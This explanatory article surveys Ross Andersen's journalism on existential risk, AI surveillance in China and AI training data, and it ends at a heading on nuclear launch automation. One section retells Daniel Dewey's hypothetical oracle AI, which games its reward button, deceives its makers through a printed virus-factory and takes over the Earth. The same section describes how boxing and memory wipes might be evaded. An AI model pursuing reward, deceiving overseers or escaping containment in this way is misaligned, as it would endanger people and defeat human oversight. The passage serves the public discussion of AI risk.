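# Ross Andersen's journalism on existential risk, AI surveillance and OpenAI

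## Andersen's career, his interview with Nick Bostrom and the essay "Omens"

Ross Andersen is an American magazine writer and editor who covers science, technology and the long-term future of humanity. He brought the academic study of human extinction to general readers with an interview in The Atlantic in 2012 and with the essay *Omens*, which the online magazine Aeon published in February 2013. Since then he has reported on artificial intelligence (AI) in China and at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

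Andersen was science editor of the Los Angeles Review of Books and then deputy editor of Aeon, according to *Ross Andersen*, a speaker biography from a science journalism conference (WCSJ2017). He joined The Atlantic as a senior editor in June 2015 and became deputy editor in August 2019 (Thompson, 2019, *Ross Andersen tapped as The Atlantic deputy editor*). By late 2025 he was a staff writer there, with a book, *The Long Search*, forthcoming from Random House, according to *Ross Andersen*, a media archive entry (Grabien). In *A Day in the Life of Ross Andersen* (2016), he said that he had made his name at Aeon with very long essays and that astronomy was the closest thing he had to a beat. One of the Aeon essays, "Exodus" (2014), grew out of an interview with Elon Musk about settling Mars.

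A few terms recur in Andersen's work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing the chance of a good future. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a capable person, and a superintelligence is an intellect far superior to any human's. Alignment is the effort to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. A large language model, such as GPT-4, is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) studied existential risk at Oxford from 2005 to 2024 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

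### The 2012 interview

The Atlantic published Andersen's conversation with Bostrom, "We're Underestimating the Risk of Human Extinction", on 6 March 2012. Andersen began by asking why anyone should spend money on improbable disasters when people are suffering now. Bostrom replied that when a person lives should matter no more than where they live, just as someone on the moon would not count for less. He argued that if humanity survives, it might last billions of years and settle other solar systems, so future people could vastly outnumber the living. Even a very small reduction in the risk of extinction would then outweigh curing malaria or ending poverty.

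The comparison with space supports only part of that conclusion. Somebody on the moon already exists, whereas most of the people in Bostrom's sum will exist only if humanity survives. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether never being born is a loss to anyone. A reader who thinks it isn't a loss can give future people full weight once they exist and still reject the sum. One commenter on a web forum whose members already followed the subject rejected both of Bostrom's premises, that future people count equally and that their importance grows with their numbers. He also thought the premises were a poor way to open, because the average newspaper reader would not see why anyone held them.

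Bostrom worried little about asteroids and supervolcanoes. Humans have survived natural hazards for about 100,000 years, so extinction from natural causes in the next hundred years looks unlikely, and the craters on the Earth and the moon suggest that large impacts are rare. Humans have no such record with engineered pathogens or machine intelligence.

Andersen raised an objection to the argument from survival. No species observes its own extinction, so every species that looks back will find an unbroken record of survival, however dangerous its surroundings. Bostrom agreed that this complicates the estimate for some risks. He and the physicist Max Tegmark had tried to avoid this problem for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower energy state that would spread at the speed of light and give no warning. They compared when the Earth formed with when similar planets formed.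 If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, and the Earth formed too late for a high rate to be plausible.

The doomsday argument comes from the same family of reasoning, and Bostrom worked it through with round numbers. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and that at the outset you think the two totals equally likely. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so your own birth rank is roughly 100 billion. Now reason as if you were a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, a rule that Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption. The chance of drawing exactly your rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large:

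(1/2 × 1/200 billion) : (1/2 × 1/200 trillion) = 1,000 : 1

The probability of the smaller total therefore rises from 50% to about 99.9%. Intuitively, it would be odd to find yourself among the first 0.05% of all people.

Bostrom told Andersen that he was not at all sure the argument was valid. One well-known reply is that your existence is also evidence, because a future with a thousand times as many people gives you a thousand times as many chances to exist. The starting odds should therefore be 1,000 to 1 in favour of the larger total, which exactly cancels the argument's shift towards the smaller one. Bostrom has resisted this reply because the same rule would let a philosopher become nearly certain, without looking at the universe, that it contains a vast number of observers.

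Andersen also asked about expert estimates, cited in one of Bostrom's papers, that put the total existential risk for this century at around 10–20%. Bostrom compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white and grey balls, but one day it may draw a black one, a disastrous discovery, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons happen to need rare materials. If one could have been made by baking sand in a microwave oven, Bostrom said, civilisation would presumably have been doomed. The analogy is a reason to take the risk seriously, but not a reason to prefer 15% to 2%, and the estimates themselves rest on judgement.

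Bostrom also counted a permanent tyranny as an existential risk, even if nobody died of it. Technology that let a regime watch its whole population and weed out dissidents might make a dictatorship more stable than any before it. Andersen explored that possibility in his 2020 reporting on surveillance in China. Yet in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which developed the urn into a full theory, Bostrom considered intrusive global surveillance as one of the few ways a civilisation might survive drawing a black ball.

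### A week in Oxford

In 2012 Bostrom said that synthetic biology was the nearer danger and AI a longer-term one. By December, when Andersen spent a week with him in Oxford, Bostrom was writing a book about AI. He explained that he had planned a survey of existential risks, but the chapter on AI had grown too long for it. The book became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman praised.

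FHI was changing in the same direction. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, traces the institute to a gift of more than £70 million to Oxford from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. A small part of the gift paid for a few researchers for three years. At first they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, then turned towards AI in the early 2010s as progress in machine learning sped up. Bostrom did not require his staff to teach, and he put less and less pressure on them to publish in the usual academic ways.

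*Omens* opens with a dinosaur bone and a long survey of natural hazards, most of which Andersen dismisses as threats to the whole species. Later evidence counts against two of his claims. He wrote that the eruption of Toba, some 70,000 years ago, reduced humanity to a few thousand breeding pairs. *Humans thrived in South Africa through the Toba eruption about 74,000 years ago*, a 2018 paper by Eugene Smith and colleagues, reported the opposite at two coastal sites. Andersen also doubted that burning cities would send soot high enough to cause a nuclear winter, because little smoke from Kuwait's oil fires had reached the stratosphere. Smoke from Canadian forest fires did reach it in 2017. His broader judgement that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors does not depend on the evidence from Kuwait.

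### The AI with a button

The most influential part of the essay is a conversation with Daniel Dewey, a former Google engineer who had become FHI's specialist in machine superintelligence. Before describing it, Andersen warns against picturing an AI as a very clever person. A machine built to maximise human happiness might conclude that everyone should have non-lethal doses of heroin. He concedes that few people would put such a machine in charge of the world, but somebody might think it safe to build one that only answers questions, which Bostrom calls an oracle.

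Dewey's oracle has a button on its side, which its makers press whenever it solves an engineering problem. Its goal is to maximise the number of presses over the entire future. The makers expect it to earn presses by solving problems, and at first it does. It answers well and adds safety features nobody asked for, so people use it more and tell it more about the world. Then they ask for a cure for a rare disease. The oracle supplies the gene sequence of a virus that will attack the disease, and they print it. The product is a tiny factory that the oracle controls by sound. With it, the oracle can build whatever it likes, and it converts much of the Earth into machines that guard the button and press it as fast as possible. Humans are near the top of its list of threats because they might interfere, and later threats may include asteroids and the expansion of the Sun.

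*Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*, a post on Jason Kottke's blog, introduced the oracle passage as "the most harrowing thing I've read in months". Another reader, on the forum that had discussed the 2012 interview, thought the essay was perhaps the best introduction to existential risk for a general audience.

The story depends on a system coming to pursue reward because its makers trained it with reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disputed that step in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that training strengthens whatever habits happened to earn reward, and that those habits need not include pursuing reward itself. For example, a dog that learns to sit for biscuits may form a habit of sitting without planning to take control of the biscuit supply.

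Since 2013, the button has gained a real counterpart in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Ough credits two FHI alumni, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, with helping to create the method, which is now used on every major large language model. Researchers can therefore test Turner's point on real systems. They could, for instance, teach a model that its grader wants one thing and its users want another, then see whose wishes it follows. If versions from later in training followed the grader more often, the case for Turner's doubt would be somewhat weaker.

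Such a result would support the opening of Dewey's story but have little bearing on the rest, which depends on a goal that covers the whole future and a factory that nobody inspects before printing it. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks at the think tank GCRI, has a different doubt. He told Ough that AI seems to be heading towards many systems rather than one that breaks out and takes over, but said the technology might change direction again and make the older forecasts look right.

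Andersen then imagined locking the oracle in a vault in the Alaskan wilderness, ringed with explosives and inside a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. It could answer only yes or no. Its keepers would prevent it from tapping out Morse code with its cooling fans, and they might wipe its memory after every question.

Limiting the oracle to one-bit answers would do some good, since a gene sequence 10,000 letters long carries 20,000 bits and would take 20,000 answers to dictate. But Dewey doubted that wiping the machine's memory would work. It needs facts about the world to answer anything useful, and it might reconstruct its own past from those facts. It could notice that people were using technology they could not have invented alone, or wonder why they had only now switched on a machine they had been able to build for years. If it guessed that it had been switched on before, it might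 start leaving messages for its later selves. Dewey said that anyone who wants to hide the world from a superintelligence needs a concrete technical reason to believe that it will not see through the deception.

He called the caged machine "your enemy", which is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's advice, earlier in the essay, to think of an AI as like a hurricane, strong but indifferent. Developers have connected their models to the internet and sold access to them rather than keeping them in a vault.

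Andersen reported that AGI could be ten great insights away, each of which might take an Einstein. He asked Dewey about a recent breakthrough in neural networks by Geoffrey Hinton's team in Toronto. Dewey thought the really impressive work was hidden in the AI journals, and pointed to a University of Alberta program that had learned to play a three-dimensional Pac-Man without being told the rules. Its only feedback was punishment when a ghost caught it. Hinton's line of work mattered more over the next decade, since large language models descend from it. Dewey's example was still relevant, because learning from reward and punishment later became a standard part of how companies train those models.

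### The great filter

Over dinner Bostrom told Andersen he hoped that Curiosity, the rover NASA had just landed on Mars, would find no signs of past life. (NASA had given the rover the narrower task of learning whether Mars had ever been habitable.) Bostrom's reasoning starts from the fact that astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. Many planets are far older than the Earth, and researchers at FHI thought a civilisation with self-copying probes could settle the Milky Way in less than a million years. Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, concluded that something must stop dead matter from turning into a galaxy-wide civilisation, and he called it the great filter.

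The filter may lie behind us, if life almost never begins or almost never gets beyond single cells. It may also lie ahead, in some discovery that destroys every species that makes it. Suppose the galaxy has ten billion suitable planets and none has produced a visible civilisation. The chance that any one planet will do so is then probably below about one in ten billion. That number is the product of the chances at every step from chemistry to starships, so if one step proves easy, the others must be harder, and some of them are still to come. Microbes on Mars, if they had arisen independently of life on Earth, would remove the origin of life from the list of likely obstacles. A fossil vertebrate would be much worse news, because it would remove nearly every step leading to animals like us.

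Five years later Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, all at FHI, argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the lack of any sign of alien civilisations may need no special explanation. They wrote that people had expected to find others because they multiplied single best guesses. Their simplest illustration has nine steps, each with an unknown probability between 0 and 0.2. If you use the average, 0.1, for every step, the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should hold about 100 civilisations. If you instead draw each probability at random from its range, and do this many times, about 21% of the galaxies come out empty, because a few low draws make the whole product much smaller.

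The uncertainty about how likely life is to begin is far wider than that. Using ranges meant to reflect it, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53% and 99.6%, after accounting for the lack of any sign of other civilizations. If so, that silence is weak evidence of a disaster ahead. Bostrom's inference from Mars still partly holds, because finding life that began independently there would rule out the very low probabilities on which much of this result depends. The silence would then be puzzling again.

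### Poverty or extinction

On his last day in Oxford, Andersen visited Ord, who had founded Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective causes. Ord and his wife hoped to give away £1 million over their careers. Because Ord was so careful with his donations, Andersen wanted to know whether he thought extinction was more pressing than poverty. Ord was not sure, and had split his efforts between the two, hoping to work out which mattered more. He found it "increasingly plausible" that existential risk was the biggest moral issue in the world.

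In his interview with Andersen for "Exodus", which Aeon published in September 2014, Elon Musk argued for settling other planets. Gizmodo's *We Have a “Duty” to Explore Space, Says Elon Musk* quotes Musk's humanitarian case, which is that poverty and disease would hardly matter after a catastrophe that ended humanity. Andersen was sympathetic, and Lowy Institute's *Elon Musk's mission to Mars* (2014) quotes him calling Musk a revivalist "for those of us who still buy into cosmic manifest destiny". Bostrom had been less enthusiastic about space colonies in 2012, when he told Andersen that a well-stocked bunker on Earth would be much cheaper.

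In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He had helped found the effective altruism movement, and by then he and many others in it had embraced longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is the key moral priority of our time.

In 2021 Aeon, which had introduced many readers to these ideas, published an attack on them. In *Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Émile Torres, a former adherent, argued that longtermism treats people as containers for value, so that real suffering seems negligible beside trillions of possible lives. Torres warned that such large stakes can make almost any means look justified. Torres also thought that the technological expansion longtermists hope for is the main source of existential risk.

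The objection is strongest when the probabilities are tiny and the imagined populations huge, as in Bostrom's opening argument of 2012. It is much weaker if Ord's estimate is roughly right, because a one-in-six chance of killing eight billion living people amounts to more than a billion expected deaths, which is urgent even without counting people not yet born. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the estimates, which are the least certain part of the subject.

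Torres also found a 1996 email in which Bostrom had made a racist claim about intelligence. Bostrom published the email himself in January 2023 with an apology, and critics took both the email and the apology as evidence that longtermism had roots in eugenics. Oxford suspended him and investigated. That August, it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere.

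By then FHI was already shrinking. The university had frozen the institute's hiring in late 2020, after years of friction with the Faculty of Philosophy over paperwork and grants, and closed it on 16 April 2024. Bostrom told Ough that the university had cited a lack of capacity to manage the institute and had denied any link with the email. Oxford has not contradicted him and gave no specific reason in its public statement.

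Former colleagues disagree about the cause and about the work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once a senior member of staff, wrote that FHI had suffered badly for being uncooperative. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, thinks that much of its research was poor, and that it was wrong to treat existential risks separately when the same institutions and incentives produce many of them. Ord and some of the others now work at Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford with no tie to the university.

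## "The Panopticon Is Already Here" (2020): AI surveillance in China

In 2012 Bostrom told Andersen that surveillance technology might make a tyranny permanent. Andersen went to Beijing in the summer of 2019 to report on a government that had such technology. The Atlantic published his article, *The Panopticon Is Already Here*, online in July 2020 and in its September issue. He argued that Xi Jinping's government was building an AI system to find dissenters before they could organise, and that it was selling the components abroad.

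The title refers to a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. The cells form a ring around a single guard, who can look into any of them at any time. The prisoners never know whether he is looking, so they behave as though he were. A panopticon can therefore influence people's behavior even when nobody is watching them, which complicates the later dispute over whether China has built one.

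### The layers of the system

Andersen reported that China had hundreds of millions of surveillance cameras and that algorithms checked much of the footage for threats. The telecom firm China Tower was installing 1.9 million facial-recognition cameras with SenseTime, an AI company. He expected that the state would "in the near future" be able to identify everyone who entered a public space, but it could not do so yet. In 2018, a government camera mistook a face on the side of a bus for a jaywalker.

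China's more than one billion phones also recorded what people did out of sight of cameras, including their searches, the websites they visited and their payments. A new rule required telecom companies to scan the face of anyone who signed up for service, so the authorities could link a phone's records to a face. Andersen thought the state could join these existing records to people's messages, tax returns, medical files and DNA. But he acknowledged that most personal data was stored separately, even within single companies, partly because of turf wars between agencies. He saw no hard political barrier to combining the data, because the law already required private firms to help the intelligence services.

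City Brain, a software platform from Alibaba, was supposed to combine the data streams. Many of its proposed uses were mundane, such as timing traffic lights and planning subway lines. As evidence of a darker use, Andersen cited an activist who in 2018 had broken into a facial-recognition system that Alibaba hosted and that referred to City Brain. The system could identify Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the north-western region of Xinjiang, by their features, and it recorded whether people were smiling and which phones passed by. Andersen wrote that City Brain had not yet fully integrated its surveillance functions. He then imagined a model of a whole city, updated every second with data from drones, self-driving cars and smart mattresses, and eventually software that read people's unspoken reactions to a speech by Xi. He cited technology that might make the mattresses and the reaction-reading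 software possible, but no government plan for either.

The top layer consists of what he called "precog algorithms", after the psychics who foresee murders in the film *Minority Report*. They would give all citizens a constantly updated score of the threat they posed to the Communist Party. If someone's score rose, the system could stop them from buying a train ticket or lock the doors around them until the police came. Andersen wrote nearly all of this in the conditional, and most of the article is about the future, although its title is in the present tense.

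He did have two working precedents. One was the coronavirus health code, an app that gave people a green, yellow or red status that determined whether they could take a train or enter a building. It also sent their health and travel data to the police without notifying them. Andersen warned that emergency data-sharing of this kind could become permanent, as some of the internet controls from the 2008 Beijing Olympics had. In summer 2022, authorities in Henan province reportedly abused the codes by turning them red to stop people travelling to protest about their frozen bank deposits. The codes lost most of their purpose that December, when Beijing dropped its main pandemic restrictions, but what happened to the data-sharing behind them is much harder to see from outside.

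The other precedent was Xinjiang, where Andersen had to speculate least. He reported that the state had put more than a million Uyghurs in camps and was watching the rest more intensely than any other population on Earth. Police made Uyghurs install apps that searched their chats for Quran verses. Sharing a group text with someone who had recently been to a mosque could lead to detention, and staying offline looked suspicious too. Officers noted whether a person had started leaving home by the back door. They took blood, DNA and voice recordings at compulsory "health checks". The government also used people to do the watching, moving thousands of Han Chinese, the country's majority, into Uyghur homes to monitor the families.

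Andersen concluded that Xi was using Xinjiang as a laboratory. CETC, the state company that had built much of the surveillance system there, was advertising pilot projects in richer provinces as the groundwork for a national rollout. Andersen named SenseTime, CloudWalk, Megvii, Hikvision, iFlytek and Meiya Pico as willing partners, and quoted SenseTime's chief executive calling the government his company's "largest data source".

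### Why it might be hard to escape

Coups and mass protests bring down most autocrats, and both require people to organise. Andersen argued that pervasive automated surveillance could make large-scale organising impossible, so dictatorships might no longer end in the usual ways. Mao Zedong had needed informers in every work unit, but an algorithm would do their job around the clock. A government could also buy it ready-made.

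Andersen asked little of democracies. Michael Kratsios, then the US government's chief technology officer, told him that democracies had to lead in AI if they wanted Western values built into it. Andersen replied, in effect, that only China's citizens could stop the system. He ended the article by saying that until those citizens won their liberty, free people elsewhere would have to hope that someone outside China built the most intelligent machines. Sam Altman has since made a similar argument for OpenAI's work.

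Andersen's conversation with Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had published the "Beijing AI Principles" in 2019, shows what he demands of technology workers. Andersen asked what would happen when the government's interests conflicted with those principles. Zeng said he was "still in a learning phase on that problem". Andersen then asked him to imagine security agents breaking down his door and demanding the password to an AI they wanted to put into a billion robot soldiers. Zeng said he would destroy his computer and leave. Andersen wrote that freeing China might take a million such acts of disobedience, though his reporting suggests that one refusal would achieve little, since several start-ups were competing for the work.

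### How much the system sees

Three months later ChinaFile, an online magazine published by the Asia Society, released *State of Surveillance*, a study of about 76,000 government procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020. Authorities in 998 counties, a third of China's total, had bought surveillance equipment in 2019 alone. But ChinaFile found that China's leaders had not built an all-seeing panopticon and that analysts too often mistook official rhetoric for results. The notices listed more than 8,500 separate state and Party bodies as buyers. No single database held all the data, and an advanced tracking system might be unable to follow someone across a county line. One county in Gansu province sought nearly 400 new cameras in 2019 but listed only five as suitable for facial recognition.

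ChinaFile also questioned the idea of Xinjiang as a laboratory, and The China Project's *China's invasive surveillance state is not yet a panopticon* pointed out that much reporting on the subject relies on this idea. Most of the equipment in Xinjiang belonged to the same national programmes as equipment elsewhere. The region differed because police treated whole ethnic groups as suspects and put checkpoints and small police stations all over its towns. If that is right, the rest of the country has less to fear from new technology arriving from Xinjiang than from a decision to treat more people as Uyghurs are treated now.

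Procurement notices are also limited as evidence, because officials may not have got what they requested. A district of Harbin asked for software to predict who might turn to terrorism, and nobody outside knows whether it worked. Andersen had also conceded much of the fragmentation. He and ChinaFile disagree mainly about how much weight to give plans. Charles Rollet, who reported on video surveillance for the trade site IPVM, told ChinaFile that it was "inaccurate and silly" to portray the China of 2020 as an Orwellian state, but that it could become one.

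Bentham's panopticon depends on inmates knowing that a guard may be watching. People in Xinjiang knew they were being watched, and the anthropologist Darren Byler told ChinaFile that rumours made people there think the system was better than it was. Elsewhere in China, many citizens did not realise how closely the state could watch them, and some officials asked for equipment that people wouldn't notice. Hidden cameras can help catch people but cannot frighten them into obedience, so Andersen's title suits Xinjiang much better than the rest of the country.

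The patchwork has since become more capable. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how Chinese authorities expanded their use of AI between 2023 and 2025. In Shanghai's Pudong district, a city brain with access to at least 290,000 cameras tracks 150 "vital signs", from emergency calls to rubbish violations. One town in the district ordered software to watch for crowds and raise alarms, which it could pass to the city brain. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese large language model, to its own city brain, and many police bureaus made similar announcements that year.

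AI has also moved into prosecution, which Andersen hardly discussed. In Shanghai, a case-handling system recommends sentences. A prosecutor who wants probation when the model recommends prison has to explain why and fill in an approval form. Defence lawyers cannot examine the model. iFlytek, one of the companies on Andersen's list, had placed its language model in 89 courts and other judicial bodies by October 2024.

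Language models could help with the problem that ChinaFile identified, since they can sort through reports and records that different offices keep in different forms. Ryan and colleagues think this is probably what makes the models valuable for city brains, but say such uses are still at an early stage. They also warn that officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate, and they did not check each claim in detail, so their evidence has much the same weakness as Andersen's.

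### False alarms and protests

Even a finished system would make mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that these mistakes put a limit on what any autocrat can get from prediction. They imagine a population of one million with ten real threats, and a system that judges 99% of people correctly:

Threats caught: 0.99 × 10 ≈ 10

Innocent people flagged: 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

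Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. The police can set a stricter threshold, but then they miss some real opponents. Suppose they cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% and as a result catch only six of the ten opponents. They still have about 1,000 innocent suspects, and the other four opponents are free to organise.

A better system can reduce both kinds of error at once, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. With one false alarm per 100,000 people, the same city would have only about ten innocent suspects. They argue more persuasively that such accuracy would not last. People change their slang and leave their phones at home, and local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors, so the system keeps learning from bad data.

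They also think false alarms hurt a regime by creating grievances. Andersen wrote that the state would instead encourage false alarms, since people who fear being flagged will police themselves. The evidence suggests that the effect depends on who suffers the errors. In Xinjiang, early versions of the police software wrongly marked some people as high risk, and, according to Ryan and colleagues, officers had orders to follow it anyway. Those mistakes caused the government little trouble at home. Pandemic controls, by contrast, fell on the Han majority too. In November 2022, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper in protest, and within weeks the government had abandoned most of the controls.

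These White Paper protests count against Andersen's boldest claim, that mass political action might become impossible. The aftermath supports a more modest version, since the surveillance system failed to prevent the protests but was good at finding the people who took part. Police traced protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, and warned them at home not to protest again. Anastasopoulos and Lian similarly argue that AI can confirm the identity of someone the police already suspect but is far less reliable at picking unknown opponents out of millions.

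*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues, has the best measurement of how facial-recognition AI affects protest. It cites Andersen's article as anecdotal evidence of how local governments use the technology. Simply comparing places would be misleading, because police buy the technology where there has been unrest, so the places with the most AI might also have the most protests. The economists instead used local weather, because some weather makes unrest more likely to break out in a place when there is already unrest elsewhere in China. They tested whether the same weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more facial-recognition AI.

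An increase of one standard deviation in a police force's stock of AI, which is a typical difference between places, cut the weather's effect on protest by about a quarter. AI and cameras together cut it by about half. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference. The estimates are imprecise, and places that bought more may have differed in other ways, although the economists tested several of the most likely alternative explanations. They do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Their result is consistent with surveillance making protest harder but not impossible.

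They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. That fits Andersen's point that Xi can watch the population without the manpower Mao needed.

### Exports

Andersen called China the world's leading seller of AI surveillance equipment and listed customers from Malaysia to Ecuador. In Serbia, Huawei was helping set up a "safe-city system" with facial recognition. Zimbabwe had agreed to send pictures of its inhabitants to CloudWalk, which could use them to improve software that had worked poorly on dark skin. In his clearest example of repression, which was older and did not depend on AI, ZTE had sold Ethiopia a phone network with a back door for the government, and interrogators later played dissidents recordings of their own calls.

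In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), the same economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues, counted 1,636 AI deals between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215, so Andersen was right that China led, though its lead was narrow. The two countries' customers differed more. Among the hundred largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 deals with Chinese sellers and 0.8 with American ones, while the average mature democracy made 1.6 with Chinese sellers and 2.4 with American ones.

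Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. They did not buy more of China's other advanced technology in those years, and mature democracies did not show this pattern. This is good evidence that some governments want the equipment for political control, but weaker evidence that it gives them control. Democratic institutions declined around the time of these purchases, but a government that is cracking down may buy cameras and weaken the courts for the same reason. The figures also count deals rather than money or cameras, so a large national network counts the same as a small contract.

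### The American lead

Andersen reported that industry analysts expected the United States to keep its lead in AI for at least another decade, until 2030 or later. He thought China might have supremacy "within range" by then. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are still American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. The forecast has held so far, but the American lead is much smaller than it might have suggested.

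Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI changed quickly during 2026. In the spring, the US government's testing centre judged DeepSeek's V4 to be about eight months behind and thought the gap was growing, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek put the delay at three to six months. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, which compares benchmark scores, had Chinese models 6% behind in June, against an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In July the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the remaining US lead might be gone. These measures are hard to compare, and public benchmark scores call for some caution because the government testers found that V4 did worse in private tests than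 DeepSeek's own report implied.

The AI race may matter less for surveillance than Andersen's ending implies. He himself called the American lead "cold comfort", since China was already building and exporting surveillance tools. Chinese companies held the top four places in a US government ranking of facial-recognition algorithms that Beraja and colleagues cited in 2023. The police bureaus that installed DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 needed a language model they could run themselves, even if it was not the best in the world.

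## Two essays of 2023: the supply of training text and AI in nuclear command

Andersen ended his article on China hoping that someone elsewhere would build the most intelligent machines. In January 2023, seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he questioned whether anyone could build them, suggesting in his Atlantic essay *What Happens When AI Has Read Everything?* that AI might run out of good prose to learn from. In May he turned to a danger that did not depend on superintelligence. He argued in *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* that nuclear powers would be tempted to let software decide when to launch, and should agree in advance not to.

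### The supply of good prose

A language model improves when its developers use more computing power, but to get the full benefit they also have to give it more to read. The usual recipe in 2022 came from DeepMind, whose researchers had found that a model does best for its cost when it reads about 20 tokens for each of its parameters. (A token is a piece of text, on average about four-fifths of an English word, and parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.) The computing power needed is roughly proportional to the parameters multiplied by the tokens, so developers should increase both together:

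100 times the computing power = 10 times the parameters × 10 times the text

Andersen wrote that models trained on books produced much better prose than models trained on social-media posts, and that few things are harder to produce than good prose. He estimated that ten trillion words would cover all digitised books and scientific papers and much of the blogosphere. A future model might process all of it in a few months, then take two hours each January to process the previous year's books and papers.

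His forecast came from *Will we run out of data?*, a 2022 paper from the research group Epoch by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues. They estimated that there were about nine trillion words of high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers and filtered web pages, and that the total was growing by 4% or 5% a year. The largest training set already held about two trillion words, and training sets were doubling in size every 16 months. At that pace, the largest would reach nine trillion words in a little under three years. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers would "almost surely" use up the high-quality text before 2027 if the trends continued.

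According to the essay's subtitle, the dream of an artificial mind might never come true. Epoch's researchers were much less worried. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary of the same work, they called their assumptions unrealistic because developers would probably find ways for models to learn more from each word. Based on a poll of team members, they estimated a roughly 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of AI training by 2040.

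Andersen, too, had doubts about the need for ever more text. He wrote that his 13-year-old son had read far fewer words than ChatGPT but understood them with more subtlety, so if the boy's mind ran on algorithms, they were better ones. The blogger Ann Althouse, who quoted the passage in January 2023, didn't see why the answer was to add more text. She said she got a lot out of rereading the very best things and stopping to think.

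In 2024 Epoch AI raised its estimate of the stock of usable training text to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. One reason was that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss, which effectively makes the supply two to five times larger. The other was that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and papers, and there are many more of them. Epoch now expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with 80% confidence.

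When the stock of training text runs out depends partly on business decisions. A small model trained on a great deal of text is cheaper to run than a large one, so companies often use well over 20 tokens per parameter. Meta exceeded that ratio about tenfold with Llama 3-70B. Epoch calculated that if developers had exceeded it a hundredfold, they would have used up the stock by 2025.

Thinking before answering became important in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing. To train one, developers give a model problems with answers that a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the successful ones. Because the model writes most of its own training text, this kind of training depends more on computing power and good problems than on new human writing.

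The best models have since gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, while models without this training have gained 6. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reported that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. The company therefore improved its flagship models for 18 months without first training a new base model on more text.

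The shortage has therefore not stalled AI in the way Andersen feared. But Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify, such as writing good prose.

Developers still go to some trouble to find text. In July 2026 TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies snap up old books in bulk") reported orders of 1,000 to a million books at a time. Will Depue estimates in *A Stargate for Data* that spending on outside data suppliers has reached about $7 billion a year. Chinese developers have a particular problem because only 1.3% of the web is in Chinese, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026). China's government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

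Models can also stretch the supply of training text by rewriting it, but this helps only up to a point. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes training one model to write new material for another, based on existing documents. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained more than a thousand fairly small models on mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. The best mixtures of web pages and rephrased text were about 30% rephrased, and models trained only on rephrased text did worse than models trained on the original.

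Developers run a greater risk if they train each generation of models indiscriminately on the output of the last. In a 2024 Nature paper that Silicon Canals describes, models trained this way lost the rarer features of the original data first and became narrower. (The paper's co-author Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, is not the journalist Ross Andersen.) Another team avoided the problem by keeping the original human data in the training set.

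Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, concluded that human-written text might run out by 2030 but that data as a whole would not. It projected that synthetic data, images and video would make up the difference.

### The temptation to automate a launch

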